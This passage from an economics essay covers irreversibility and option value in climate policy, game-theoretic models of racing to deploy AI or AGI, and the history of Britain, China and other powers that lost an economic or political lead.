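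Gollier and colleagues found something similar when they added a rule that pollution cannot disappear faster than it naturally decays. For people with logarithmic utility, weak signals made no difference, but stronger signals made them consume less at the start, because very bad news would make them want to remove more pollution than they could. When a was 0.5, the rule added to the existing reason for caution, and first-period consumption fell below 2, compared with 4 without the rule.

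In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman argued more broadly that the probability of extreme warming, which scientists cannot rule out, may shrink too slowly as the damage grows for the average loss to have an upper limit. This happens if the value people place on extra consumption also rises steeply enough as they get poorer. A cost-benefit calculation then depends mostly on how bad the analyst allows the worst case to be. Weitzman later added that governments could safely wait and correct their course if the climate responded quickly to emissions cuts, but it does not. Saphores and Carr found a related effect in a model where a planner decides when to make a single cut in emissions whose cost cannot be recovered. The planner should make the cut immediately if the amount of pollution is unpredictable enough, but there is no simple rule if it is only slightly unpredictable.

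The risk of catastrophe also changes the comparison between the two irreversibilities. *The Optimal Control of a Stock Pollutant with Sunk Capital* (Narain and Fisher, 2000) models a disaster that becomes more likely as pollution accumulates and would permanently end all well-being. In the model's long run, the persistence of pollution calls for more investment in controls, but it makes no difference that this investment cannot be recovered. The model leaves out learning because including it would have made the equations unmanageable.

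Modeled carbon prices give some idea of the size of these effects. The Adam Smith Institute's *Climate change is three times worse than we thought apparently* quotes a calculation in which a ton of carbon dioxide does $15 of damage without a tipping point and $55 or $71 with one. That calculation also leaves out learning. Derek Lemoine and Christian Traeger included both tipping points and learning in a 2014 model. Its policymaker does not know the temperature at which the climate will tip, and learns by watching what happens as it warms. Allowing for tipping points lowered the best peak temperature by up to half a degree Celsius.

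Learning of this kind is much less useful than the research in the canyon example, because the policymaker finds out that a temperature is safe only by reaching it, and if it is not safe, the climate has already tipped. *Carbon prices for the next hundred years* (Gerlagh and Liski, 2018) also assumes that people learn about the damage from warming itself. The carbon price should then grow faster than the economy while there has been too little warming to reveal the true damage, and more slowly once warming starts to reveal it.

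### Comparing what each step leaves open

In the canyon, quasi-option value counted only what news was worth to a planner who waited, because a planner who had built the dam could not use it. Fisher and Hanemann provide a more general version, which counts the value of news after either step. The planner works out the case for acting as if no news were coming, then adds this amount:

correction = (value of later news if the planner acts now) − (value of later news if the planner waits)

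The correction is positive, which favors acting, if acting leaves the planner more able to respond to news, and negative if waiting does. The table applies the formula to the power plants. All the costs are averages, calculated on the assumption that scientists will learn the truth.

| Can the government sell the plants back? | Does waiting cross a threshold? | Cost of building now | Cost of waiting | Correction | Better choice |
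|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 20 | 10 | 0 − 15 = −15 | Wait |
| Yes | No | 5 | 10 | 15 − 15 = 0 | Build |
| No | Yes | 20 | 25 | 0 − 0 = 0 | Build |
| Yes | Yes | 5 | 25 | 15 − 0 = 15 | Build |

Without news, building costs 20 and waiting costs 25 in every row, so building is better by 5. News reverses the decision only in the top row, where the government can respond to it after waiting but not after building. In the third row, both steps are irreversible and news is worth nothing, so the decision depends only on the average costs. Irreversibility therefore favors caution about whichever step closes off the more valuable options, and a planner has to calculate which step that is. Lange and Treich (2008) reviewed the climate models in *Uncertainty, learning and ambiguity in economic models on climate policy* and likewise concluded that neither uncertainty nor learning is a general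 argument for emitting more or less today.

The calculation needs probabilities and a common scale for every loss. Aldred (2012), in *Climate change uncertainty, irreversibility and the precautionary principle*, objects that option-value arguments misrepresent uncertainty and irreversibility. People may have no basis for assigning probabilities to some climate outcomes, and may be unable to measure some losses against money. Someone who accepts this can still use the formula to work out what to ask about each step, but not to calculate a number.

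The same comparison applies to an AI race, where the two steps are racing and holding back. A country that holds back may learn that AI is easier to control than it feared. That news is valuable if the country can still catch up, but nearly worthless if its rival's lead has become self-reinforcing. A country that races may learn that AI is more dangerous than it thought, which helps only if it can still stop. Unlike the atmosphere, a rival can also move first because it expects the other side to wait.

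## Deciding when to deploy AI, with and without a rival

A government without a rival could decide when to deploy AI in much the same way as the planner in Hells Canyon. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) studied a technology that speeds up growth but may turn out to be dangerous. They concluded that a government with no rival should adopt it slowly, beginning in the parts of the economy where a disaster would do the least damage.

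### Slowing down without a rival

In their model, every sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one whose output grows faster. There may be a disaster in store, meaning that the new technology proves to have many harmful uses. If so, it strikes at an unknown time, and some of the sectors that have already switched cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes the government more confident that none is coming. If the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should switch when:

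new − old > μλη × [old/(ρ − g) + (δ − 1) × new/(ρ − G)]

The left side is the extra output the sector would gain this year, and the right side is its expected loss from the risk of getting stuck. μ is the probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly chance that it strikes if so, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The brackets contain the loss to a stuck sector, which is everything the old technology would have produced from then on, plus damage of δ times the new technology's output, minus the new technology's output itself. ρ is the discount rate, and g and G are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

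Acemoglu and Lensman tried this with a 20 percent chance of an eventual disaster, an average wait of 20 years before it struck, and an even chance that a sector could not then switch back to the old technology. The damage ranged from one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the government would put the chance of one at about 8 percent. If the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent, the new one would by then produce 13 percent more. But in a sector where the damage would be three times output, the expected loss would be about 44 percent of the old technology's output each year, so that sector should wait. Only about 3 percent of sectors should have switched after 20 years, and full adoption would take about 40.

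If the new technology grew by 3.8 percent a year instead, full adoption would take almost 60 years. Faster growth slows adoption because a more capable technology also does more harm when people misuse it. At the 4 percent discount rate in the example, damage that starts at $1 a year and lasts forever has a present value of $71 if it grows by 2.6 percent a year, and $500 if it grows by 3.8 percent. Delay costs little by comparison, because growth nearly cancels the discounting.

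This result reverses if a disaster would cost less than the technology still produces, and faster growth is then a reason to switch sooner. The formula also stops working if growth exceeds the discount rate, so someone who expects AI to make the economy grow by 10 percent a year can't use it.

Like the canyon's planner, this government is risk-neutral but still waits. Private firms would switch too early because they bear only part of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing the new technology, or banning it from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

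Their government learns as time passes, at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. That is a strong assumption for AI, since people discover many of a system's faults by using it. In *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), a firm learns both by scaling a technology up and by letting time pass, and nobody can scale it back down. Scaling up may commit society to something dangerous, and waiting delays the benefits. Some side effects appear only after enough time has passed, however widely the firm has deployed the technology.

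The regulator in Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo's model has a harder job than the canyon's planner, because the firm may know more than the regulator and may care less about harm to other people. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology itself, given what it knows, and forbids the firm to go faster. It charges the firm nothing below the limit, and it resets the limit as it learns more from either source.

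The firm might have private information that makes it want to go slower. Because the firm is more willing to take risks than society is, anything that worries it enough to slow down should worry society at least as much, so the regulator can safely allow the slowdown. Koh and Sanguanmoo proved that no policy has a better worst-case guarantee than the speed limit, and that the speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that a regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

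This is a more precise version of the advice to develop a tenth of the canyon first. It doesn't always favor caution. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments now looks premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling them up has taught people a great deal. They leave open where the limits should be and who should set them.

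Both models assume that one authority controls the pace, which is reasonable for a country regulating its own firms. But a speed limit imposed by the American or Chinese government would not bind the other country's firms.

### A rival who might move first

Helen Weeds, an economist who has studied this problem in business, describes a conference on real options at which a telecoms delegate complained about a consulting firm. The firm was now praising the value of holding an option, a month after advising his company to commit quickly and get ahead of its rivals. The speaker had no good reply. In *Real Options and Game Theory* (2002), Weeds answers that an option to wait has value only if the holder is able to wait, and a competitor may take that ability away.

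Suppose two firms could each build a factory in a market with room for one, and a firm with no competitor would build in 2040. If one firm plans to build in 2040, the other would do better to build in 2039, and so the first would do better to build in 2038. The date keeps moving earlier until being first is worth no more than being second. This is called pre-emption, and it can eliminate most of the value of waiting. Huisman and Kort (1999), in *Effects of Strategic Interactions on the Option Value of Waiting*, found that it can even be optimal to invest when the net present value is negative.

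Rivals do not always behave like this. Weeds modeled two firms that could each pay 100 to start research on the same invention, knowing that only the first to succeed would get the patent. The patent's value changed unpredictably from year to year. She chose a starting point at which the research was worth exactly what it cost, so any value in the project came from being able to wait. The table compares the combined value of the two research projects when one firm owns both and when two rivals own one each.

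| Yearly chance that a project succeeds | Yearly volatility of the patent's value | Value to one owner | Value to two rivals | What the rivals do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 40 | 12 | One moves early |
| 20% | 25% | 40 | 5 | One moves early |
| 50% | 25% | 40 | 1 | One moves early |
| 10% | 35% | 51 | 47 | Both wait |

When success comes quickly, a head start is worth more, and the rivals lose nearly all the value of waiting. When the value of the prize is more uncertain, both hold back and lose only 7 percent of the value of waiting. Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, found that two rivals in this position may wait even longer than a single firm would. They have no agreement, but each knows that if it starts, its rival will soon follow, and both will have paid for a patent race with no head start left. Weeds compares them to long-distance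 runners who stay in a pack for most of the race because anyone who sprints early will only make the others sprint too.

The runners stay together because the others can catch anyone who breaks away. A firm has much more reason to move early if its lead would last after its rival followed, for example because customers find it expensive to change suppliers. Irreversibility therefore makes waiting more valuable to a firm that is free to wait, but it also tends to make the leader's advantage last, which makes waiting more dangerous. Weeds could not say in general which effect is stronger.

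Adding more rivals does not always make the first firm invest sooner. *Strategic investment under uncertainty* (Chevalier-Roignant, Flath and colleagues, 2010) describes a three-firm model by Romain Bouis and colleagues in which the first firm invests later than it would against a single rival, though still earlier than a monopolist would. The first firm waits longer because the second hurries to invest before the third, so the first would have the market to itself for less time.

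Whether AI rivals can wait without losing too much therefore depends on whether a lead lasts. Abiri expects any lead to vanish within months, while others expect it to compound. If Abiri is right, a country that rushes ahead gets a few months' advantage and prompts its rivals to rush too.

### When news makes both sides worse off

In Hells Canyon, quasi-option value could not be negative, because the planner was free to ignore new information. That reasoning does not rule out a negative value for a country with a rival, because the rival may act on the information even if the country ignores it.

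Suppose two countries can each race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 10, and if both race, each gets 4. If only one races, the other gets nothing and the racer gets 14 if AI turns out to be decisive and 4 if not, with equal probability. If neither country can learn which it will be before choosing, racing alone is worth 9 on average, less than the 10 from holding back, so a country that expects its rival to hold back should do the same.

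Now suppose scientists announce beforehand which case is true. If AI is not decisive, both countries still hold back and get 10. If it is decisive, racing is better whatever the other side does, so both race and get 4. On average, each country gets 7 instead of 10. The quasi-option value, calculated as in the canyon example, is minus 3.

These numbers are invented, but the problem is general. *Quasi-option value under strategic interactions* (Fujii and Ishikawa, 2012) identifies conditions under which the prospect of information makes the outcome less efficient for two players facing an irreversible investment. It also shows that a noisier signal may reduce the harm. In the example, if the announcement moved the odds only from 50–50 to 55–45, racing alone would be worth at most 9.5, and both countries could still hold back.

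Quasi-option value is also harder to define in a game. The canyon's planner compared waiting with news to waiting without it, with everything else held the same. With two players, news changes what the other player does, so there is no fixed value of waiting to compare. Fujii and Ishikawa (2013), in *Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry and Dixit-Pindyck Option Values Under Strategic Interactions*, therefore redefined quasi-option value as the change in the surplus from conservation that the prospect of information brings about. They also found that Dixit and Pindyck's real option value equals the expected value of information in the standard one-player model but no longer does so with two players.

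The advice to wait because we will know more later is therefore weaker in an AI race than in a decision about whether to develop a canyon. Anyone who gives it in a race needs to explain how the rival will use the same information.

### Tan's model of the AGI race

David Tan, a finance scholar, has applied the theory of pre-emption to AGI. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two countries that could each deploy AGI. The first to do so is the leader and the other is the follower. AGI is worth V if it is safe, and π is the probability that it is. If it is unsafe, the resulting catastrophe costs each country D. Deploying costs I, which only the leader pays. S is the follower's share of the prize. The expected payoffs are:

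Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The leader gets most of the prize if AGI is safe, suffers the catastrophe if it isn't, and pays the cost either way. The follower gets the smaller share and pays nothing, but suffers the same catastrophe. Tan then asks when leading becomes better than following. The catastrophe appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out, leaving (1 − 2S)πV = I. A country should therefore deploy before its rival when V is greater than:

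I / ((1 − 2S)π)

The size of the catastrophe, D, does not appear in this threshold. According to Tan, a country that expects its rival to deploy gains no protection from holding back, so D has no effect on its decision. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

A second threshold, (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π), marks when the leader should expect a net gain after counting the catastrophe. The table gives both thresholds for the illustrative values I = 1, π = 0.5 and D = 10.

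| Follower's share | Leading beats following when V is above | The leader expects a net gain when V is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.45 | 22 | 22 |

(The last row uses a share of 5/11, which is slightly more than 0.45.) Tan calls the gap between the two thresholds the "suicide region". If the follower gets nothing and AGI is worth 6, the leader should expect to lose 3 and the follower 5, so each country would rather lead. A larger D widens the region because it raises the second threshold but not the first. The region disappears if the follower gets at least 5/11 of the prize. With an equal split, neither country gains by going first.

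The permanence of losing enters the model through S, which Tan assumes is close to zero because whoever has AGI would dominate the other side in every field. But suppose the leader takes all the benefits for thirty years, and then the two countries share them equally. For a government that discounts at 3 percent a year, the first thirty years contain about 59 percent of the total value. The follower gets half of the rest, so S is about 0.2 and the threshold for deploying first rises from 2 to about 3.4. At 1 percent, S is about 0.37 and the threshold is about 7.7. A country that believes defeat would last forever is therefore willing to deploy for a much smaller prize.

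A country that thinks it is more careful than its rival has an extra reason to go first, which Tan calls the saviour premium. If the follower gets nothing and a country puts its own chance of deploying safely at 50 percent and its rival's at 40, the threshold in the example falls from 2 to zero. Here D does matter, but it makes the country hurry. Tan points out that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified their companies' work this way.

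### What the model leaves out

The catastrophe cancels out only if both countries face exactly the same risk. In Tan's model, the probability that AGI is safe rises with the time spent on safety research, but the comparison between leader and follower assumes that if one country does not deploy, the other does so immediately, with no further research. If holding back instead delayed deployment enough to raise the probability of safety from 50 to 60 percent, the threshold in the example would rise from 2 to 4. If the loss from a catastrophe were also 100 instead of 10, the threshold would be 22. A country that can gain even a little safety by waiting should therefore care a great deal about how bad the catastrophe would be.

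The model also leaves out the possibility that both countries wait. Tan says that it does not estimate the value of the option to wait, and leaves that to future research. The model compares only the payoffs of leading and following, both of which assume that somebody has deployed. In the example where AGI is worth 6, a country loses 3 by leading and 5 by following. If neither country deploys, they might lose nothing, so a country that trusts its rival to wait should wait too.

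Tan makes the same comparison when explaining why nuclear deterrence is different. A state that does not launch a first strike can expect to survive, so Tan sets the value of holding back at zero. The losses from a war then raise the threshold for attacking. With the numbers used here, that threshold would be 12, the same as for a leader who expects a net gain when the follower gets nothing. The difference between nuclear weapons and AGI in this model therefore comes largely from assuming that a rival who could deploy AGI will do so.

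A country would rarely be certain what its rival will do. Suppose it thinks that if it waits, its rival will deploy with probability q, and that nothing is gained or lost if both wait. The expected loss is 3 from deploying and 5q from waiting, so the country should deploy only if q is above 60 percent. If the loss from a catastrophe were 20 instead of 10, q would have to be above 80 percent, and if it were 100, above 96 percent. The size of the catastrophe therefore matters when the country is unsure about its rival, because a worse catastrophe makes it more important not to deploy when the rival would have waited.

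Something similar happens in *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), which models two firms that can each deploy an AI system in the first period or test it privately and decide in the second whether to deploy. The first to deploy gets a larger share of the market. Each firm's system may be unsafe, and the two systems are likely to share the same faults because developers build them in similar ways. A firm can withdraw an unsafe system after deploying it, so the model describes ordinary products rather than a takeover.

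As the probability of an unsafe system rises, the firms first deploy too early, then deploy too little, and finally both hold back, as they would if they were cooperating. They deploy too little in the middle range because each wants the other to run the experiment. In some cases, two outcomes are stable: both firms wait if each expects the other to wait, and both deploy if each fears missing out. In those cases, a government might stop a race by changing what each firm expects.

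Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the research organization RAND, in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that the model applies before a race begins, when countries can still decide whether to take part, whereas a country already in the race should assume that its rival is accelerating. That assumption may be right for the United States and China today, but it is a claim about how the two governments behave, and the cancellation effect does not prove it.

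Most of Tan's proposals aim to change the payoffs. One is a treaty that guarantees the loser a share of the benefits, which would raise S. Another would make the leader post a deposit that it would forfeit if it deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. To eliminate the gap, the deposit would have to be twice D, which Tan admits nobody could pay if D is the cost of global ruin. A smaller deposit would still help a little.

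Tan is less hopeful about a warning shot, a limited disaster that frightens governments into cooperating. In the model, it would only raise their estimate of D, which cancels out. If countries can wait, though, a warning shot could help, because a higher D makes waiting worthwhile up to a higher probability of pre-emption. It could also backfire if each country concluded that the other was careless.

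Monitoring has mixed effects too. If inspectors show that neither side can deploy AGI for years, both can take their time. If they find that one side is nearly ready, the other may rush out an unsafe system in self-defense. Tan therefore recommends combining inspections with an agreement to share the prize. The testing talks between Washington and Beijing could prompt the same rush if they reveal how close each side is to deployment.

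### The canyon with a rival

A country that delays deploying AI may learn, for example, whether deployment would destroy something it cannot replace, but it risks a rival deploying first. The canyon example can show how much of that risk the country should accept. Building the dam immediately was worth 40, and waiting for the research was worth 47.5. Suppose a rival might build first while the planner waits, leaving the planner with nothing. If the probability of this is p, waiting is worth 47.5 × (1 − p), which is more than 40 only if p is below about 16 percent.

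Suppose the planner would keep something worth 20 after losing. Waiting is then worth 47.5 × (1 − p) + 20p, which makes it the better choice if p is below about 27 percent. If the loser kept 30, the limit would be about 43 percent. If it kept 40 or more, waiting would be at least as good even if the rival were certain to build first, because losing would be no worse than building right away. In general, when the loser keeps R, which is less than 40, waiting is better if p is below 7.5 / (47.5 − R), where 7.5 is the real option value from the original example.

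These limits apply to the whole period of waiting. If the research took five years, 16 percent would equal a risk of about 3.4 percent a year, and 27 percent about 6.2 percent a year. If it took one year, the planner could accept a much higher yearly risk. The research might also fail. With an 80 percent chance of success, waiting would be worth only 44, and a planner who would lose everything should wait only if p were below about 9 percent.

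The numbers are only illustrations. A real country would not know p and could not treat it as fixed. A believable promise to wait would lower p if the rival is preparing to build only because it expects the planner to build, but it might raise p if the rival wants the site anyway.

What the loser keeps is easier to study, because many countries have lost a lead. Some had led the world in an industry for centuries before a follower overtook them.

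## Industrial leaders that were overtaken: Britain and China

In 1750 China made about a third of the world's manufactured goods and Britain about 2 percent, according to Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*. By 1900 Britain made three times as much as China, but the United States had already overtaken Britain. China has since regained much of its former share of the world economy. Britain never regained first place, though it is far richer now than when it led.

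### The two shifts in figures

Most long-run comparisons rely on the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates of past output. The table gives shares of world gross domestic product (GDP) from his *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003).

| Percent of world GDP | 1700 | 1820 | 1870 | 1913 | 1950 | 1973 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2.9 | 5.2 | 9.0 | 8.2 | 6.5 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
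| United States | 0.1 | 1.8 | 8.8 | 18.9 | 27.3 | 22.1 | 21.4 |
| Germany | 3.7 | 3.9 | 6.5 | 8.7 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| China | 22.3 | 32.9 | 17.1 | 8.8 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 12.3 |
| Japan | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 7.8 | 7.1 |
| India | 24.4 | 16.0 | 12.1 | 7.5 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 5.4 |

The early columns are rough because Maddison had direct evidence for only 6 to 14 countries before 1820. The UCLA NAID Center's *Methodology for NAID AI Agent* advises using those figures only for broad comparisons.

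Britain's share of world GDP tripled between 1700 and 1870, fell by more than a quarter by 1950, and halved between 1950 and 2001. The change was sharper in manufacturing, where its share rose from 1.9 percent in 1750 to 22.9 percent in 1880, then fell to 18.5 percent by 1900, when the United States had 23.6 percent. Britain had drawn level with China as the largest manufacturer only around 1860, so it led for less than forty years. By 1913 Germany was ahead too, with 17.7 percent of world industrial production to Britain's 14.0 percent, according to Fordham University's *Modern History Sourcebook*. The United States also overtook Britain in world trade during the First World War, according to The Wire's *Who was most dominant in world trade*.

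Britain was never the largest economy. In 1870, when Britain was at its peak, China and India both still produced more. Losing its industrial lead didn't make Britain poorer, since its output in 2001 was twelve times its 1870 level. In terms of Tan's model, the follower's share was well above zero.

China's decline was deeper and lasted longer. Its share of world output fell from about 33 percent in 1820 to 4.5 percent in 1950, and stayed there until the 1970s. It then rose quickly, from 2 percent in 1974 to 22 percent in 2022 according to the economist Branko Milanović, whose figures Tooze quotes in *Modern growth surges*. Milanović's starting point is lower than Maddison's, but on either series China is still short of its 1820 share after about fifty years of recovery.

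Most of this decline came from growth elsewhere. China produced slightly more in 1950 than in 1820, but world output had grown almost eightfold. China's population had also grown by more than 40 percent, so the average Chinese person was a quarter poorer.

A country's share of world output depends partly on its population. In 1820 China had 37 percent of the world's people and 33 percent of its output, so the Chinese were already slightly poorer than average. *China, Europe and the Great Divergence* estimates that China was probably the richest country in the world around 1000, that Europe began to pull away around 1700, and that by 1840 Chinese income per head was about 70 percent of its level in 980. On these estimates, China's decline began well before the British navy arrived.

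China's recovery also looks different when measured by income per head. Maddison estimates that this was 90 percent of the world average in 1820 and 21 percent in 1950. *The World in PPP* (2026), a paper from the Indian prime minister's economic advisory council (EAC-PM), puts it at 18 percent in 1992 and 112 percent now. The two series don't match well, but both imply that China regained its old position relative to the world average only in this century. It has not regained its position relative to the United States, since its income per head was nearly half the American level in 1820 and is about a third today.

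### Why the leads eroded

Britain tried to keep its techniques at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting exports of machinery until 1843. The bans failed to stop the techniques from spreading. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, left for America and was soon building spinning machines in Rhode Island from memory. Countries that industrialized later could buy the machines, hire the engineers and borrow from British investors, who put large sums into foreign railways, including American ones.

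A country behind the technological frontier can grow faster than the leader by copying methods that the leader had to discover. Economists call this catch-up growth. Americans did more than copy. Maddison's *Shares of the Rich and the Rest in the World Economy* reports that they already had about one and a half times as much machinery per head as the British in 1870, and three times as much by 1913.

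Population mattered even more for total output. By 1913 American output was 2.3 times Britain's, but output per person was only about 8 percent higher, because the United States had 98 million people and Britain had 46 million. Once both countries used similar methods, Britain could not stay ahead in total output.

In two well-known theories, the cost of being the leader also contributes to its decline. In 1981 the political scientist Robert Gilpin argued that a dominant state's position becomes more expensive to defend over time, because rivals copy its techniques and grow stronger while its own people want to spend more on themselves. Eventually the state cannot afford its commitments, and Gilpin thought a major war had usually decided who would replace it. In 1987 the historian Paul Kennedy described "imperial overstretch", in which a state takes on more military commitments than its economy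 can support.

Britain's finances after 1914 fit this account. Its government debt rose from about £650 million in 1914 to more than £7 billion in 1919, and at the end of the Second World War it had to borrow $3.75 billion from the United States. But the American economy was already more than twice as large as Britain's before the First World War. Overstretch probably sped up Britain's later decline, but it does not explain why Britain lost first place.

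China's decline had other causes. Maddison emphasizes what Western Europe gained before 1820, including printing, experimental science, universities, banks and enforceable contracts. He also emphasizes what most of Asia lacked until after the Second World War, mainly capital, schooling and growing trade. Wars made things worse, and China's population fell by 23 million between 1820 and 1870. The imperial powers mostly avoided fighting each other in the nineteenth century and cooperated at China's expense, so China could not play them off against each other, as a weak country sometimes can.

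### Ding on diffusion

In a 2024 book, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the usual explanation of why technological revolutions raise some great powers above others gets the history wrong. In that explanation, a country invents something, dominates the new industry and uses the profits to overtake its rivals. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reviews the book and includes his reply.

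Ding argues that a country wins by spreading a general purpose technology, such as electricity, more widely through its economy than its rivals do. This requires training large numbers of ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant scientists. In Britain, mechanics' institutes held night lectures for working people during the first industrial revolution. In the late nineteenth century, German chemists made many of the breakthroughs, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across its factories. In the 1980s, Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics, but American businesses adopted computers more widely, and productivity rose in the 1990s.

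If Ding is right, a country that reaches advanced AI second could still come out ahead. He thinks the United States is currently better placed than China to spread AI, because it has more computer scientists and AI specialists across its economy. The Stimson Center, which also stresses use over invention, suspects that China is better placed.

David Kang, one of the reviewers, offers a simpler explanation for why Japan did not overtake the United States. Japan had far fewer people, so it would have needed a much higher income per head to match the American economy. China has four times the American population and needs only a quarter of the American income per head. Ding replies that national power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that Japan came close on both. At Japan's peak in the early 1990s, its income per head was about 85 percent of the American level and its total output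 71 percent.

Kang's argument fits the British case, where population accounted for most of the American lead in total output. Ding's explains productivity better. Americans produced about 13 percent less per hour than the British in 1820 and 19 percent more in 1913. But Maddison also estimated that total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labor and capital do not explain, grew at almost the same rate in both countries between 1870 and 1913. The American gain came largely from more machines and buildings per worker, which partly reflects diffusion and partly just investment.

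Daniel Drezner, another reviewer, objects that people can identify a general purpose technology only in hindsight, and that the gains take decades to arrive, too long for politicians to plan around. That delay gives a country that has just lost a race to invent something time to catch up. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI might be an exception, since it could replace workers quickly and drive its own spread. If it is, Ding's argument is much less reassuring for a country that falls behind.

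### Losers that never came back

Rome defeated Carthage, a trading power in what is now Tunisia, in 201 BC, and took its fleet and overseas territory. Carthage recovered so well that, according to the Roman historian Livy, it offered after only ten years to pay off a fifty-year indemnity in full, but Rome refused. Once the payments ended, Rome attacked again, and in 146 BC its army destroyed the city and enslaved the survivors. Carthage's recovery probably helped provoke its destruction. A later Roman city on the site became one of the largest in the western empire.

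Spanish conquerors and their many indigenous allies took the Aztec capital in 1521, during a smallpox epidemic. Spaniards captured the Inca ruler in 1532 and crushed the last independent Inca state in 1572. Neither state returned. In Maddison's estimates, Mexico's population fell from 7.5 million in 1500 to 2.5 million in 1600 and did not pass its 1500 level until sometime between 1820 and 1870, by which time many Mexicans had European ancestors.

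Population figures for a territory can hide a loss of this kind. The land that is now the United States had about 2 million people in 1500, 1 million in 1700 and 10 million in 1820. The total recovered within about a century, but nearly all of the people living there in 1820 were of European or African descent, and the Indigenous population, which had fallen by half, had not recovered.

India's people survived colonial rule and grew in number throughout it. The East India Company's victory at Plassey in 1757 began about 190 years of British control, during which India's share of world output fell from perhaps a fifth to about 4 percent. India became independent in 1947 and was on its way to becoming a republic, with no prospect of restoring the Mughal emperors who had ruled before the British.

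So what recovers after a defeat may be a people, a state or a form of government, and each can recover without the others.

| Loser | The population | The state | The form of government |
|---|---|---|---|
| China after 1839 | Larger than in 1820 by 1913, but poorer | Survived, with foreign legal privileges until the 1940s | Monarchy ended in 1912 and never returned |
| India after 1757 | Grew throughout | Independent after about 190 years | Mughal rule never returned |
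| Japan after 1945 | Output back to its prewar level by 1955 | Independent after about 7 years | Still governed under a constitution from the occupation |
| Aztecs after 1521 | Mexico's total recovered after more than 300 years | Never returned | Never returned |
| Carthage after 146 BC | Romans killed or enslaved the survivors | Never returned | Never returned |

American officials who warn about losing to China mostly fear for their country's independence and democracy, and China's GDP after 1978 is weak evidence about either. The defeats of the nineteenth century helped cause a permanent loss for people who cared above all about the Qing dynasty, even though Chinese people are now much richer than they were under the emperors. Japan's case is awkward in another way, because the victors permanently changed its government and most Japanese now seem content with the result. Whether a change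 of government is a disaster depends on who makes the change and what kind of government replaces the old one.

The available statistics also overrepresent losers who recovered. Maddison's tables list countries that exist today, so they have a row for Austria but none for Carthage or the Aztec empire. Suppose ten states suffer a serious defeat, six recover after an average of 150 years, and four disappear. A researcher who starts from a list of modern countries would find only the six that recovered and conclude that defeats last about 150 years, even though four of the ten were permanent.

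Historical accounts are also biased in the other direction. Historians remember Carthage because its end was so complete, and they pay less attention to defeats that a state recovered from within a decade. There is no full list of defeats, so historians can't reliably estimate what share were permanent.

### The White House and the Great Divergence

In January 2026 the White House published the Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, which examines whether AI will cause another Great Divergence if it proves as transformative as the Industrial Revolution. Historians use the term for the period when industrial countries pulled far ahead of the rest of the world.

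The paper compares countries on AI investment, performance and adoption, which does not quite answer the question. It finds that the United States leads on most measures, followed by China and then the European Union. American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with $9 billion in China, and the United States had about 74 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025. The paper then describes the Trump administration's policies for "American AI dominance". It implies that countries leading in AI now may pull away as the early industrializers did, so America should make sure that it leads.

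History supports only part of this inference. The Great Divergence left most of Asia behind for more than a century. In Maddison's estimates, the average person in today's rich countries had 1.9 times the income of the average person elsewhere in 1820, 5.2 times in 1950 and 6.7 times in 1973. But a group of countries pulled ahead, and the United States, which industrialized after Britain, later overtook it. American history is therefore a better argument for adopting AI early and widely than for being first.

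The divergence also began to reverse. The gap had narrowed to 6.1 times by 2003, and Maddison expected it to reach 4.4 by 2030. Japan's income per head rose from a fifth of the American level in 1950 to more than two-thirds in 1973, and Taiwan and South Korea grew almost as fast. The Council itself says that the last 25 years "have seen a great convergence". It cites a Microsoft report that seven countries had a model in the top 200, and that the best model from Israel, the last of the seven, was only 11 months behind the American frontier.

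However, the Council says that AGI, the case that worries people most, is mostly beyond the scope of its analysis, which concerns AI that can do some human tasks but not all. It also quotes an estimate that the economy could grow by 45 percent a year if AI could do everything people do. Past catch-up growth relied on followers learning faster than leaders could discover, and it is unclear whether it would continue at such speeds.

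Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) uses the same precedent and states that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold in the Industrial Revolution. Maddison's table shows an eightfold rise only when measured from 1500. The share tripled from 1700 to 1870 and was below a tenth even at its peak.

### How long recovery took, and what made it possible

The quickest of these recoveries took about 25 years, counting recovery as reaching two-thirds of the leader's income per head. Foreigners held privileges in China for about a century, and the country took nearly two centuries to regain its old income relative to the world average. Mexico's population took more than three centuries to recover. Carthage and the Aztec and Inca states never recovered.

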